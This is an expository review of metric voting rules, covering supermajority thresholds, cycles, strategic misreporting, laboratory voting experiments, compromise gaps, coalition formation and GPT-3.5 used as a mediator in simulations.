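For straight-line distance, the same threshold also rules out cycles. By a theorem in geometry, there is a point c such that every half-space containing c includes at least n/(d + 1) of the n ideal points. Suppose more than d/(d + 1) of the members prefer y to x. Then fewer than n/(d + 1) ideal points lie on x's side of the boundary halfway between x and y, so c must be on y's side. Every change therefore brings the outcome closer to c, as if c were the ideal point of a median member. If the cooperative required four of its five members to approve any change to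 a three-category budget, its decisions could not cycle.

A threshold of exactly two thirds is not enough to prevent cycles in a plane. If 100 members have their ideal points at each corner of the triangle and a change requires 200 of the 300 votes, the group still moves from P to Q to R and back to P. Shapiro and Talmon's cooperative requires a two-thirds majority for constitutional amendments.

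*Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* (De Azevedo and Hennebelle, 2026) shows that the two-thirds bound also applies when the group must choose from a fixed list of points in a plane. Any such list contains an option that no other listed option can beat with more than two thirds of the votes. The bound still holds if the list consists of the members' ideal points, but it rises to three quarters if members measure distance by the sum of the absolute differences in coordinates or by the largest such difference.

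As the number of dimensions grows, Greenberg's threshold approaches unanimity. In 1988, Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff obtained a lower threshold by assuming a large electorate whose ideal points are spread over a convex region, with a density that is a concave function of position. Under this assumption, no proposal can attract more than 1 − 1/e of the voters, or about 63.2%, away from the mean ideal point, whatever the number of dimensions. A 64% requirement therefore makes the mean unbeatable. With straight-line distance, it also prevents cycles, because every successful change brings the outcome closer to the mean. But the assumption fails for an electorate divided into three distant camps, as in the triangle, and it hardly applies to a cooperative of five.

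An unbeatable outcome does not always prevent cycles. Suppose the three members can choose only P, Q, R or the centre of the triangle. The centre beats each of the others by two votes to one, so it is the Condorcet winner, and the group would never leave it. But if the group starts at P, the median-gain rule selects Q, which scores 0.25, over the centre, which scores 0.048. The group then cycles through P, Q and R forever and never reaches the centre.

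### Reaching a stable outcome, or choosing several

Whether an unbeaten outcome exists and whether majority votes can lead a group to it are therefore separate questions. With an odd number of members and straight-line distance, an unbeaten outcome anywhere in the space beats every other outcome directly. With an even number, it may only tie with some of them. *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* (Bhattacharya and Ciardiello, 2026) proves that a finite series of majority votes can still reach it from anywhere if it is the only unbeaten outcome, it is not on the boundary of the space or at a member's ideal point, and no three ideal points are on one line.

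For example, suppose four members have their ideal points at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and a change requires three votes. The centre, (0, 0), is unbeaten. If the status quo is (0.2, 0), only two members prefer the centre, so the group cannot move there directly. But it can get there in two votes, because three members prefer (0.1, 0.1) to the status quo and three prefer the centre to (0.1, 0.1).

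The general proof uses the lines that join opposite pairs of ideal points, which all pass through the unbeaten outcome. A majority always prefers a move straight towards one of these lines. The group can therefore zigzag inwards by moving towards two of the lines in turn and then, if necessary, spiral around the unbeaten outcome until it reaches a point which that outcome beats. The theorem shows only that such a path exists, and a rule that always adopts the highest-scoring proposal may not follow it.

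Another response to cycles is to choose several outcomes instead of one. A set of outcomes is a **Condorcet-winning set** if there is no outcome outside it that more than half of the voters prefer to every outcome in the set. In the triangle, the points A and B form such a set, because only the voter at C could prefer some other outcome to both.

De Azevedo and Hennebelle report that five candidates are enough for such a set in any election, and that some elections need three. For candidates in a plane, Lassota and colleagues prove that four are enough if voters measure distance by the sum of the absolute coordinate differences. They draw a vertical and a horizontal line through the median voter positions and take the candidate closest to the crossing in each quarter. At least half of the voters prefer that candidate to any other in the same quarter. De Azevedo and Hennebelle extend the bound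 of four to straight-line distance. They also prove that three are enough when the candidates are the voters themselves and distance is the sum of the absolute coordinate differences, even against a challenger placed anywhere in the plane.

A group can use this idea to elect a panel of representatives or draw up a shortlist. But it cannot adopt three budgets at once, and the options on a shortlist may form a majority cycle.

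## How far voters can gain by misreporting

The cycles above arise even when every member reports their true ideal point. Members may also gain by reporting a false one. Under the median-gain rule, they have no reason to misreport on a line when k is more than half of n, because the rule then takes a median with fixed phantom votes.

The exception is an even group in which k is exactly half of n. Shapiro and Talmon overlook it because their proof assumes that a single position in the ordered list of votes determines the outcome. In such a group, a move to the left and a move to the right can both have enough support, so a member can make their preferred direction win by exaggerating. For example, if two members want −1 and 2, the status quo is 0 and k = 1, honest votes give 2. The first member can change the outcome to −2.5, which is closer to −1, by voting for it.

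### Two misreports in the plane

Shapiro and Talmon give two examples of profitable misreports in the plane. In both, the group has three members, the status quo is at the origin, and two members must gain.

In the first example, the ideal points are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). None of these points benefits two members, so the status quo survives if members vote honestly and nothing else is proposed. If the first member reports (0.5, 0.5), that point becomes a proposal. The second member gains 0.293 from it, so it passes, and the first member's true gain is also 0.293.

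The first member could have got this result without lying, by voting honestly and then submitting (0.5, 0.5) as a further proposal, which would have had the same two supporters. Shapiro and Talmon prove that, in general, a proposal from which a member truly gains has as many supporters when the member submits it after an honest vote as when the member falsely votes for it.

A member can still benefit from a different lie, even if somebody always finds the best compromise. With honest votes, (0.5, 0.5) has the highest score of any point in the plane. If the first member reports (1.3, −0.3), the highest-scoring point moves to about (0.53, 0.47), and the member's true gain rises from 0.293 to 0.338. The best compromise gives the two supporters equal gains, calculated from their reported ideal points. The false report moves the first member's ideal point directly away from the second member's,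 so the point that equalises the gains shifts towards the first member.

In the second example, the ideal points are (2.5, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, −1). The table shows what happens if the first member reports (5, −5).

| First member's vote | Proposal | Gains as the group calculates them | Score | First member's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 1), honest | (2.5, 1) | 2.69, 0.43, −2.62 | 0.43 | 2.69 |
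| (2.5, 1), honest | (1, 2) | 0.89, 2.24, −2.19 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| (5, −5), false | (1, 2) | −0.99, 2.24, −2.19 | −0.99 | 0.89 |
| (5, −5), false | (2.5, 1) | 0.57, 0.43, −2.62 | 0.43 | 2.69 |
| (5, −5), false | (−0.35, −1.43) | 0.64, −1.45, 0.64 | 0.64 | −1.06 |

With honest votes, (1, 2) wins and the first member gains 0.89. The false vote makes the first member appear to lose from (1, 2), so (1, 2) no longer has two supporters. The member's true ideal, (2.5, 1), can then win, and the member would gain 2.69. Shapiro and Talmon treat (2.5, 1) as the automatic winner, but it is no longer anybody's vote, so the member has to submit it as a further proposal.

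An honest vote followed by a proposal cannot do as well for the first member. A proposal can beat (1, 2) only if it gives the second member more than 0.89, and every such point is worth less than 2.24 to the first member.

But the misreport is risky, because the false vote also counts when the group scores everyone else's proposals. The last row of the table shows the highest-scoring point in the plane after the misreport. The third member has good reason to propose it, and it would defeat (2.5, 1) with the first member's apparent support. The first member would then be worse off than under the status quo. If they had voted honestly, the best compromise would have been worth 1.56 to them.

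Shapiro and Talmon argue that every profitable misreport either defeats its own purpose or achieves something that an honest proposal could achieve. Part of the argument is sound. A member can lower the leader's score only if they gain at least that score from the leader, and can raise a rival's score only if they gain no more than the rival's score, which is lower, from the rival. A member who can do both therefore prefers the leader and has no reason to replace it. But this argument doesn't cover the second example, because the false vote there lowers the leader's score and leaves the score of (2.5, 1) unchanged.

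### What the protocol theorem proves

Shapiro and Talmon's main theorem on honesty covers a whole epoch, from the sealed votes to the final decision. It states that, when k is n/2 rounded up, no misreport **weakly dominates** honest voting. This means that if a misreport does better than honesty against one set of votes by the other members, it does worse against another.

The proof makes one member's vote decisive. Suppose the member of the cooperative who wants a 25% commission considers reporting 60%. If two of the other members vote for 25% and two for 60%, an honest vote sets the commission at 25% and the false one sets it at 60%. The same construction works for any true and false ideal points in any metric space. With an even number of members, splitting the others equally leaves one over, who votes for the status quo.

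This is much weaker than strategyproofness, under which honesty is never worse. The theorem requires only one set of votes in which honesty is better, and allows any number in which it is worse. Plurality voting has the same property. A voter who prefers Carol would regret voting for Bob if Carol and Bob were otherwise tied. But if Carol has no chance and Bob is level with Alice, voting for Bob may well be better.

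Every rule has this property if it does not depend on who cast which vote and always follows a unanimous vote. Suppose a member's true ideal point is v and they consider reporting w instead. A unanimous vote for v gives v and a unanimous vote for w gives w, so if the votes switch from v to w one at a time, the outcome must stop being v at some step. Since it does not matter who cast which vote, the member who switches at that step could be the one considering the misreport. That member would get v by voting honestly and a different outcome by voting for w.

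The argument also proves two conjectures by Shapiro and Talmon. The first is that their theorem holds for thresholds above a simple majority, where their own construction would need more voters than the group has. The second is that it holds for the version of their rule that ranks proposals by average gain, which they checked only for small cases such as three members on a line. Both versions select any outcome that wins a unanimous vote, and neither depends on names as long as the tie-break doesn't. The argument therefore applies to both, since the theorem lets us choose an epoch in which nobody makes a further proposal.

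But the property guarantees little, because the same argument applies to averaging the members' votes, and under that rule one member can often get any outcome they like.

Sealed votes offer a more practical protection. In both examples in the plane, the first member had to know the other ideal points to choose a profitable lie. If the votes are sealed, the member has to guess, and nobody can correct a false vote after the count. Sealing does not always eliminate the advantage of misreporting, although Shapiro and Talmon conclude that it does. Five colleagues may know each other's views well, and the group opens all the votes in every epoch, so members can use the votes from one decision to prepare for the next. A member who is fairly sure of the others' ideal points may reasonably decide that a lie is worth the risk.

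A group of members can also misreport together. Shapiro and Talmon show that if their false votes create enough support for a proposal that lacked it, at least one of them does not truly gain from that proposal. That member would need some other reason to take part, such as a promise of support in a later vote.

### The geometric median

The total-distance rule limits what a member can achieve by misreporting, because every member pulls on the outcome with the same force. But misreporting lets a member choose the direction of their pull, and in two or more dimensions this can help them.

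El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example with three voters. One voter is so far to the right that their pull always points almost exactly right. The three pulls cancel only when they are 120 degrees apart, so the geometric median must lie on a fixed line through the second voter's ideal point. The third voter's report determines only where on this line it falls. If the third voter is honest, the direction from the outcome to their ideal point is at 60 degrees to the line. Their best misreport moves the outcome to the point on the line closest to their ideal point. Honest reporting leaves the outcome about 1.15 times as far from their ideal point as this misreport does.

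El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this ratio has no upper limit. When there are many other voters, the outcomes one voter can bring about form roughly an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions. The best of these outcomes for the voter is the one closest to their ideal point, but an honest vote leads to the one where the voter's pull balances everybody else's. If the other votes lie almost on one line, the ellipse is long and thin, and the honest outcome can be many times as far from the voter's ideal point as the best one.

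A large ratio need not mean a large gain. One vote is only a small part of the total pull, so for a given pattern of opinion the ellipse shrinks as the group grows. The ratio can then be large only for a voter whose ideal point is very close to the outcome. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that their proof requires the ideal point to be in a very precise position, and they think strong incentives to lie are unlikely in practice.

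They also prove that, with a probability that approaches 1 as the group grows, the geometric median is at most about 1 + α times as far from an honest voter's ideal as it would be after that voter's best misreport. The value of α depends on how unevenly the total distance curves in different directions around the geometric median. If it curves equally in all directions, α is zero. If the greatest curvature is four times the smallest, α is between 0.25 and 3.

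The guarantee has several conditions:

- The votes are independent draws from a single distribution.
- The distribution has a smooth density on a convex region, and its average distance from the origin is finite.
- The space has at least five dimensions.

The proof needs the last condition to keep random votes far enough from the geometric median, because the total distance has a sharp corner at every vote. A budget with m categories has only m − 1 dimensions, so the guarantee requires at least six categories and does not cover the cooperative's budget. Independence is also doubtful when members belong to parties or discuss the decision before they vote.

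Strategic voting could also make the problem worse. El-Mhamdi and colleagues found that a strategic voter does best by reporting a point closer to the line or plane where most of the other votes lie. If many voters do this, the votes become even flatter, which gives everyone else more incentive to misreport. In the extreme, the group would ignore every question except the most divisive one.

One possible remedy is to rescale the axes before computing the geometric median, so that voters pull less strongly on the most divisive questions. In a large group, the right rescaling would remove a voter's incentive to lie if that voter's priorities are known. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether such a rescaling always exists and how to compute it.

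### Why averaging votes invites exaggeration

The mean gives more influence to a member who reports a more distant point. If n members vote and the others' votes add up to S, a member who wants the outcome v can get it by reporting nv − S, provided the rules allow that vote. In a group of five, a five-point change in one vote moves the mean by one point.

When everyone exaggerates, the limits of the scale determine the result. *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) describes the equilibrium on a line, building on earlier work on the mean. Members whose ideal is below the outcome vote for the bottom of the scale, and those whose ideal is above it vote for the top. At most one member votes for anything in between, and if one does, the outcome is that member's ideal.

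Suppose the cooperative averages votes on a scale from 0% to 100%. In equilibrium, the members who want 10%, 15% and 18% all vote for 0%, the member who wants 25% votes for 100%, and the member who wants 22% votes for 10%. The average is 22%, which is also the median of the honest votes and four evenly spaced phantom votes. If the cooperative allowed only rates from 0% to 30%, the equilibrium average would be 18%, so whoever sets the scale has some power over the outcome.

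Contrary to what Shapiro and Talmon say, a member cannot always manipulate the average-gain version of their rule by exaggerating, because averaging gains is different from averaging votes. On a line with an odd number of members and a bare majority, the median ideal point has the highest average gain, so exaggerating does not help. In the plane, ranking by average gain favours the smallest total distance, so members can gain from misreporting in the way that El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe.

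### What people do in experiments

Puppe and Rollmann (2021) tested whether people misreport when they can gain by it, in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*. In October 2015, 120 people, mainly students in Karlsruhe, voted in groups of five on how to divide 100 units of money among three projects. Half the groups used the mean and the other half a **normalised median**, which scales the median shares so that they add up to the whole budget.

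Puppe and Rollmann assigned each participant an ideal budget and paid them more the closer the outcome came to it, measured by the sum of absolute differences. Each group worked with three sets of ideal budgets. For each set, it voted five times when participants knew only their own ideal budget and three times when they knew everyone's. Puppe and Rollmann chose the sets so that the most obvious equilibrium gave the same budget under both rules. Any difference in the results should therefore come from how people voted.

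| Result | Mean | Normalised median |
|---|---|---|
| Honest votes | 6.2% | 19.0% |
| Outcomes equal to the honest outcome | 0% | 13.5% |
| Efficient outcomes when ideals were known | 64.8% | 88.9% |
| Average payoff per round, in points | 33.3 | 39.3 |

Under the mean, participants quickly learned to exaggerate. About 36% of votes exactly matched the equilibrium strategy. When participants knew only their own ideal budgets, the share of honest votes, excluding one role in which honesty was the equilibrium strategy, fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth. Participants saw only the outcomes and not each other's votes, but this secrecy did not prevent exaggeration under the mean, where a voter can tell from the previous result which way to exaggerate.

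People voted honestly about three times as often under the normalised median, but four fifths of their votes were still false. About 60% of votes were best responses if everyone else was honest. Many of these were false votes that did not change the outcome, so the voter lost nothing by casting them. When everyone's ideal was known, the participants whose votes mattered most were honest in 42% of cases, compared with 19% for the rest. Some participants wrote in a questionnaire that they had tried to "irritate the others". Such votes could do more harm under the median-gain rule, which also uses each vote as a proposal.

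In two of the sets of ideal budgets, one participant could gain by misreporting under the normalised median. One set was (20, 20, 60), (10, 65, 25), (10, 8, 82), (70, 10, 20) and (5, 10, 85). With honest votes, the outcome is (12.5, 12.5, 75). If the first participant reports (35, 35, 30), the medians are 10, 10 and 30, which scale up to (20, 20, 60), the participant's ideal budget. No participant who had such an opportunity found it, even when they knew everyone's ideal budget.

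This suggests that complicated manipulation may be less of a threat than simple manipulation. Shapiro and Talmon cite the experiment in support of median rules, but it did not test their median-gain rule, and people who voted falsely under the normalised median often had nothing to gain. The higher payoffs also depend partly on the payment formula, which rewarded outcomes very close to a participant's ideal far more than moderately close ones. The normalised median was still better when measured by total distance, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

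Louis and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a line with 135 students in Cyprus. Groups of five chose a whole number from 1 to 100, usually over 80 rounds. One set of participants used the mean, another the median, and a third the "Olympic mean", which drops the highest and lowest votes before averaging. Everyone knew the others' ideal points, and could watch the votes and change their own until the round ended.

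Most votes under the mean and the Olympic mean were at one end of the scale, so dropping two votes did little to stop exaggeration, though extreme members did vote somewhat closer to their ideal points. On average, the outcome was 17.0 points from the median member's ideal under the mean, 13.3 under the Olympic mean and 2.3 under the median. The published version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), also concludes that people keep voting for extremes unless the rule drops nearly all the votes, but finds that trimming promotes efficiency.

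People behaved differently when they voted on real projects. In July 2017, Puppe and Rollmann (2022, *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*) invited 510 students to divide money between a bicycle workshop and a campus garden. The students were in groups of 17, each with €100 to allocate, and half the groups used the mean and half the median. Of the 140 students who voted, 74 were in mean groups and 66 in median groups. Puppe and Rollmann expected more extreme votes under the mean, but found no significant difference in the distribution or variance of the votes.

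They take this as a sign that people did not vote strategically under the mean. The experiment could not measure honesty directly, because nobody knew the students' true ideal budgets. The students also voted only once, so they could not learn from earlier rounds, and they received no payment that depended on the result. In the laboratory, a fifth of the votes under the mean were also honest in the first round, but honest votes nearly disappeared with repetition. A cooperative that votes on its budget every year, with its members' own money at stake, may be more like the laboratory groups than the students.

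## Choosing only among submitted proposals

Even if everyone votes honestly, the median-gain rule can adopt only an outcome that somebody has submitted. This restriction keeps the calculation small. If 1,000 members rank twenty priorities, the group measures at most two million distances in a round, which a computer can do easily. Finding the ranking with the smallest total distance, by contrast, is NP-hard.

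Shapiro and Talmon show that scoring takes polynomial time for every kind of decision, so the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. For texts, doubling both the number of members and the length of the longest draft multiplies the work by about sixteen. Finding a good proposal to score is still as hard as before. Proposers don't have to find the best one, since any proposal that scores higher than the current leader is an improvement, but the group cannot adopt a good compromise unless someone finds it.

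### The compromise gap

Shapiro and Talmon measure the possible loss by the **compromise gap**, the difference between the highest score anywhere in the space and the highest score among the members' own ideal points. The gap matters only if some outcome has a positive score. When the cooperative's commission is 20% and a change needs four supporters, the best ideal point scores −2 and the status quo scores 0, so the gap is 2. The cooperative loses nothing in this case, because no change could pass anyway.

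On a line, the gap is zero whenever a change can pass, because the best cut is to the k-th lowest ideal point and the best increase is to the k-th highest. One of the votes therefore has the highest possible score. Shapiro and Talmon state the theorem only for an odd number of members and a simple majority.

In any metric space, choosing only among submitted proposals lowers the best achievable score by at most the distance from the best outcome, x\*, to the nearest ideal point, p. Suppose k members each gain at least t from x\*. Replacing x\* with p changes each member's gain by at most d(x\*, p), so those k members each still gain at least t − d(x\*, p). The score of p is therefore at most d(x\*, p) below the best possible.

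A star-shaped space shows that the gap can be this large. Suppose three members live at the ends of three 1 km roads that meet at a junction, and they measure distance by road. They currently meet at the first member's home and can choose a new place only if at least two of them would gain.

| Meeting place | Gain of member 1 | Gain of member 2 | Gain of member 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member's home (status quo) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
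| Second member's home | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Third member's home | −2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Junction | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The second and third members would both gain from meeting at the junction, but neither would gain from meeting at the other's home. If the members propose only their own homes, the meeting place stays where it is. The gap is 1 km, the same as the distance from the junction to the nearest home.

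A larger group can have the same problem. If 100 members live at the ends of 100 such roads, 99 of them would gain from a move to the junction, but a move to any one member's home would benefit only that member.

The gap in the cooperative's budget decision also reaches the bound. It is about 0.096, which equals the distance from the best budget to the fourth member's ideal. The cooperative's actual loss is only 0.067 because it can keep the equal split, which scores 0.

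### A guarantee for total distance

A group that wants a small total distance risks less by choosing only among ideal points. Let x\* be the outcome with the smallest total distance, D, and let dᵢ be member i's distance from it. By the triangle inequality, the ideal points of members i and j are at most dᵢ + dⱼ apart. Adding this up over everyone except j shows that the total distance to j's ideal point is at most

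(D − dⱼ) + (n − 1)dⱼ = D + (n − 2)dⱼ.

The average of dⱼ over all members is D/n, so these bounds average D + (n − 2)D/n = (2 − 2/n)D. At least one ideal point has a total distance no greater than this average, so the best ideal point has a total distance of at most 2 − 2/n times the minimum. This factor is 1.6 for five members and less than 2 for a group of any size.

The star also reaches this bound, since the total distance is 3 km from the junction and 4 km from each home, a ratio of 4/3. The loss can be much smaller. In the budget example, the total distance to the third member's ideal is only about 2% above the minimum.

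No such ratio exists for the median gain, because in the star the best ideal point scores 0 and the junction scores 1. This happens because the group measures gains from the status quo, not because it takes a median. If the group judged outcomes by their median distance instead, some ideal point would always have a median distance at most twice the minimum. By the triangle inequality, if the ideal points of k members are within r of the best outcome, they are within 2r of each other.

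The total gain has the same weakness as the median gain. Moving to the junction reduces the total distance from 4 km to 3 km, but moving to another member's home leaves it at 4 km. A group that ranks proposals by average gain would therefore also need somebody to suggest the junction.

### When the group knows only rankings

Work on **metric distortion** concerns a different loss, which arises because the group knows only how each voter ranks the candidates. Voters and candidates are again points in a metric space. A rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the winner's total distance from the voters to the best candidate's.

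Suppose one voter prefers Alice and another prefers Bob. If the first is halfway between the candidates and the second is exactly where Bob is, Alice's total distance from the voters is three times Bob's. The reverse is equally possible, so no rule without randomness can guarantee a ratio below 3, and some rules achieve exactly 3. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023) were the first to get below 3, using a lottery that guarantees 2.753, in *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier*. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) reduced this to 2.1248 in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*. No lottery can guarantee less than about 2.1126.

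The list of candidates also matters here. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) use a star in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* to show that a group sometimes has to consider a candidate whom nobody ranks first. On a line, this problem does not arise if the voters are themselves the candidates. Cembrano and Shahkarami (2025) explain in *Metric Distortion in Peer Selection* that the group can then infer the voters' order from the rankings and choose the median voter without knowing any distances.

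### Splitting the difference

Shapiro and Talmon test a simple method for finding compromises. It scores the outcome halfway between each pair of proposals, and adds the best of these midpoints as a new proposal if it scores higher than every existing one. Two committees or rankings can have several midpoints, in which case the method tries a limited number of them. In the star, the junction is halfway between the second and third members' homes, so the method closes the whole gap.

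In the cooperative's budget decision, the best midpoint is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), halfway between the first and third members' ideals. Its median gain is 0.044, which closes about three quarters of the gap. But it benefits the first, third and fifth members, whereas the best budget benefits the third, fourth and fifth. Adding this midpoint to the list and repeating the method finds nothing better, so the cooperative would stop there unless someone tried another search method. The search method would then have determined which members are in the winning majority.

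Shapiro and Talmon tested how well midpoints work in general by generating random votes in four kinds of space, with between 200 and 500 sets of votes for each combination of space and group size. They found the best possible score for committees and rankings by checking every option. For the plane and budgets, they searched a grid of points. The table gives some of their results.

| Space | Voters | Cases with a gap | Average share of the gap closed |
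|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 5 | 99% | 41% |
| Plane | 21 | 100% | 79% |
| Plane | 51 | 96% | 96% |
| Budgets with three categories | 5 | 93% | 40% |
| Budgets with three categories | 21 | 98% | 82% |
| Committees from eight candidates | 5 | 69% | 97% |
| Committees from eight candidates | 21 | 36% | 100% |
| Rankings of six items | 5 | 85% | 67% |
| Rankings of six items | 21 | 72% | 84% |

The method works better in larger groups partly because they have more pairs of votes. Five votes in the plane have only 10 midpoints, while 51 have 1,275. Choosing a committee is easier because there are fewer possible outcomes, and one of the votes is more often the best outcome.

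Shapiro and Talmon define the average share once over only the cases in which the method found an improvement, and once over all cases with a gap. The numbers fit the second definition. For five voters and six candidates, for example, 39.4% of cases had a gap and the method found an improvement in 39.2%. The reported share is 99.5%, which is 39.2 divided by 39.4, so cases without an improvement must count as zero.

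The results for large groups in the plane seem to slightly overstate how close the midpoints came to the best outcome. With 51 voters, the method found an improvement in 98% of cases, but the grid search found a gap in only 96%, so the grid must have missed the best outcome in some cases.

The simulations also do not show how large the gaps were, so some of the 99% may have been trivial. Under Shapiro and Talmon's definition, a midpoint counts as closing part of the gap even if it only raises the best score from one negative number to a higher one, and so still could not pass.

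A more serious limit is that the votes were spread evenly at random and did not come from a real group. Members of real groups often fall into a few camps, so even a large group may have few distinct midpoints. Suppose 300 members are divided equally among the corners of the triangle ABC, with the status quo on AB, 0.375 from A. They have the same three midpoints as a group of three, and the best midpoint scores 0.125, half the highest possible score. Shapiro and Talmon acknowledge that the method has no worst-case guarantee.

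### Building a coalition

Members can also look for compromises by negotiating. In the model of Elkind and colleagues, each member belongs to a coalition that backs one proposal, which everyone in the coalition prefers to the status quo. Members want to be on the winning side, so they will join a larger coalition even if its proposal suits them less, as long as they still prefer it to the status quo. The process succeeds if everyone who prefers the most widely supported proposal to the status quo ends up in one coalition backing it.

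Elkind and colleagues compare four kinds of move.

| Move | What happens | Where success is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | One member joins another coalition that is at least as large | None of the spaces studied |
| Follow | A whole coalition adopts another's proposal | Line |
| Merge | Two coalitions unite behind a new proposal | Line, and trees with the status quo at the root |
| Compromise | Members of two coalitions form a larger one around a new proposal and leave the others behind | Euclidean space of any dimension, and the same trees |

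An example in the plane shows why coalitions may need to leave members behind. The status quo is (0, 0). One coalition backs (−3, 3) and has members with ideal points at (−3, 3) and (−3, 4). Another backs (3, 3) and has members with ideal points at (3, 3) and (3, 4). All four members prefer (0, 3) to the status quo, so the coalitions can merge behind it. But if the first coalition also has a member at (−4, 0) and the second has one at (4, 0), these two prefer the status quo to (0, 3) and would block a merger. The other four can still form a new coalition without them.

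For committees, negotiations between two coalitions may not be enough. Suppose no board is in place, and five members want {A}, {B}, {A, B}, {C} and {A, C}. The first, third and fifth prefer the board {A} to having no board. But if the first member backs {A}, the second and third back {B}, and the fourth and fifth back {C}, any two coalitions contain at most two supporters of {A}. They can't form a group larger than the existing coalitions of two, so all three coalitions have to negotiate at once. Elkind and colleagues prove that with d candidates, where d is at least three, the members may need a negotiation among at least d coalitions. With four candidates, they may need a negotiation among five.

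The negotiations always end, but Elkind and colleagues can guarantee only that a series of compromises among n members takes at most nⁿ steps, or 3,125 for five members. In Euclidean space, a successful series of at most n² + 1 steps always exists, although the members may not follow it.

Even a successful negotiation may not end at the proposal with the highest median gain, because the goal is to find the proposal with the most supporters. In the cooperative, a cut in the commission from 20% to 19.9% has the same three supporters as a cut to 18%, so the process could stop at either. Elkind and colleagues also do not say how to find the compromises, and expect a member or an outside mediator to suggest them.

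### When discussion changes people's minds

Ben Zvi, Leizerovich and Talmon (2021), in *Iterative Deliberation via Metric Aggregation*, assume that discussion moves the ideal points themselves. In each round, the group uses a voting rule to find a winner, and every member's ideal point then moves a fixed distance closer to it. The process ends if all members come to want the same outcome.

If the winner is the outcome with the smallest total distance, this always happens, in any metric space, and the winner never changes, so the group ends up agreeing on the outcome it would have chosen without discussion. As with the rule's monotonicity, this is because no other outcome's total distance falls by more than the winner's when members move towards the winner. The number of rounds is the largest initial distance from the winner divided by the length of a step, rounded up.

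With other rules and distances, the members may never agree. Suppose they measure distance by the largest difference on any axis, and the winner is the mean of the votes. If the votes are (−4, 2, 2), (2, −4, 2) and (2, 2, −4), the winner is (0, 0, 0). If every member then adds 1 to all three coordinates, each vote moves by 1 and is 1 closer to the old winner. But the mean also moves, to (1, 1, 1), so the votes are as far from the new winner as they were from the old one. This can happen in every round, so the votes and the winner can keep moving together forever. Ben Zvi and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with straight-line distance.

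A change in members' views can also add a missing compromise to the list of proposals. In the star, if everyone's ideal point moves 1 km towards the current meeting place, those of the second and third members both reach the junction. The junction therefore becomes a proposal, and it wins. But these two members would have gained from the junction without changing their minds, if somebody had suggested it.

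### Compromises written by AI

Even a midpoint between two texts is hard to find, because the compromise has to make sense. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, use a language model as the mediator that Elkind and colleagues left unspecified. They tested it in simulations with 10 to 1,000 members, each with a preferred sentence of up to 15 words about how to deal with global warming.

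OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote these sentences. Another program, Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, turned each sentence into a list of 512 numbers meant to represent its meaning, and the angle between two lists determined the distance between the sentences. Each round of the simulation had three steps:

1. The mediator picked two coalitions and asked GPT-3.5 for ten sentences that combined the ones they backed.
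2. It proposed the sentence closest to the average of the two, with more weight for the larger coalition.
3. Members joined a new coalition behind this sentence if it was closer to their own than the status quo was. In some versions, they sometimes accepted a sentence that was farther away.

The simulation ended when one coalition had a majority. When GPT-3.5 wrote several drafts and the metric was used to choose among them, this took an average of 4.8 to 5.5 rounds across three wordings of the request. It took 7.5 rounds when GPT-3.5 wrote only one sentence each time, and 41.8 when it wrote a random sentence. Choosing among several drafts therefore took about a third fewer rounds than writing only one sentence.

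Some simulations had not ended after 10,000 rounds. This happened only when members strictly followed their own preferences and could not leave a coalition unless enough of its other members also approved the new sentence.

These results provide little evidence about whether people would accept the compromises. No person read the sentences, and the simulated members accepted or rejected each sentence based on the same distance the mediator used to choose it. Briman and colleagues acknowledge that distances between these lists of numbers may not always reflect preferences. Even random sentences eventually won a majority, so the test was not very demanding. The mediator also had access to every member's ideal sentence, as it would under Shapiro and Talmon's procedure once the group had opened the votes.

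Under that procedure, an AI mediator has no vote, but it can still influence which members gain if it finds several compromises with enough support and suggests only one. The other members can prevent this only by finding a higher-scoring proposal themselves.

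## Whether distance matches what people want

The rules described so far take one point from each member and use the metric to derive the rest of that member's preferences. If the metric misrepresents those preferences, the group can count a member as supporting a proposal they would vote against. The group would not notice the mistake, because it does not ask members about the proposal itself.

### Three assumptions

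A group that uses one distance for everybody assumes that members with the same ideal point agree about every other outcome. It also assumes that no item's value depends on another item, and that changes of the same size do equal harm in every direction. The table shows how each assumption fails for a budget and for a legal text.

| Assumption | Budget | Legal text |
|---|---|---|
| Same ideal point, same preferences | Two members want 50% for marketing. If it gets only 40%, one wants the rest to go to infrastructure and the other to benefits. | Two members want thirty days' notice before an expulsion. Failing that, one would accept fourteen days and the other would rather have no power to expel. |
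| No item depends on another | A member wants 10% for booking software and 5% for training, and has no use for either alone. | One clause creates an appeals panel and another lets it overturn expulsions. The first is pointless without the second. |
| Equal loss in every direction | Insurance costs 10% of the budget. Two points more would be a small waste, but two points less would leave the cooperative uninsured. | Deleting the sentence that limits members' liability is one edit, and so is deleting the sentence that thanks the founders. |

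Bulteau and colleagues concede the first two problems. They write that distances "cannot express dependencies" among candidates or budget items, or relations of meaning between the sentences of a law. They also call it a major caveat that members with the same ideal point may disagree about other outcomes. They suggest letting members state more complicated preferences on their ballots, or alternating between voting and discussion. In the second approach, the metric would be used only to generate proposals, and the members would decide whether these are better than the status quo.

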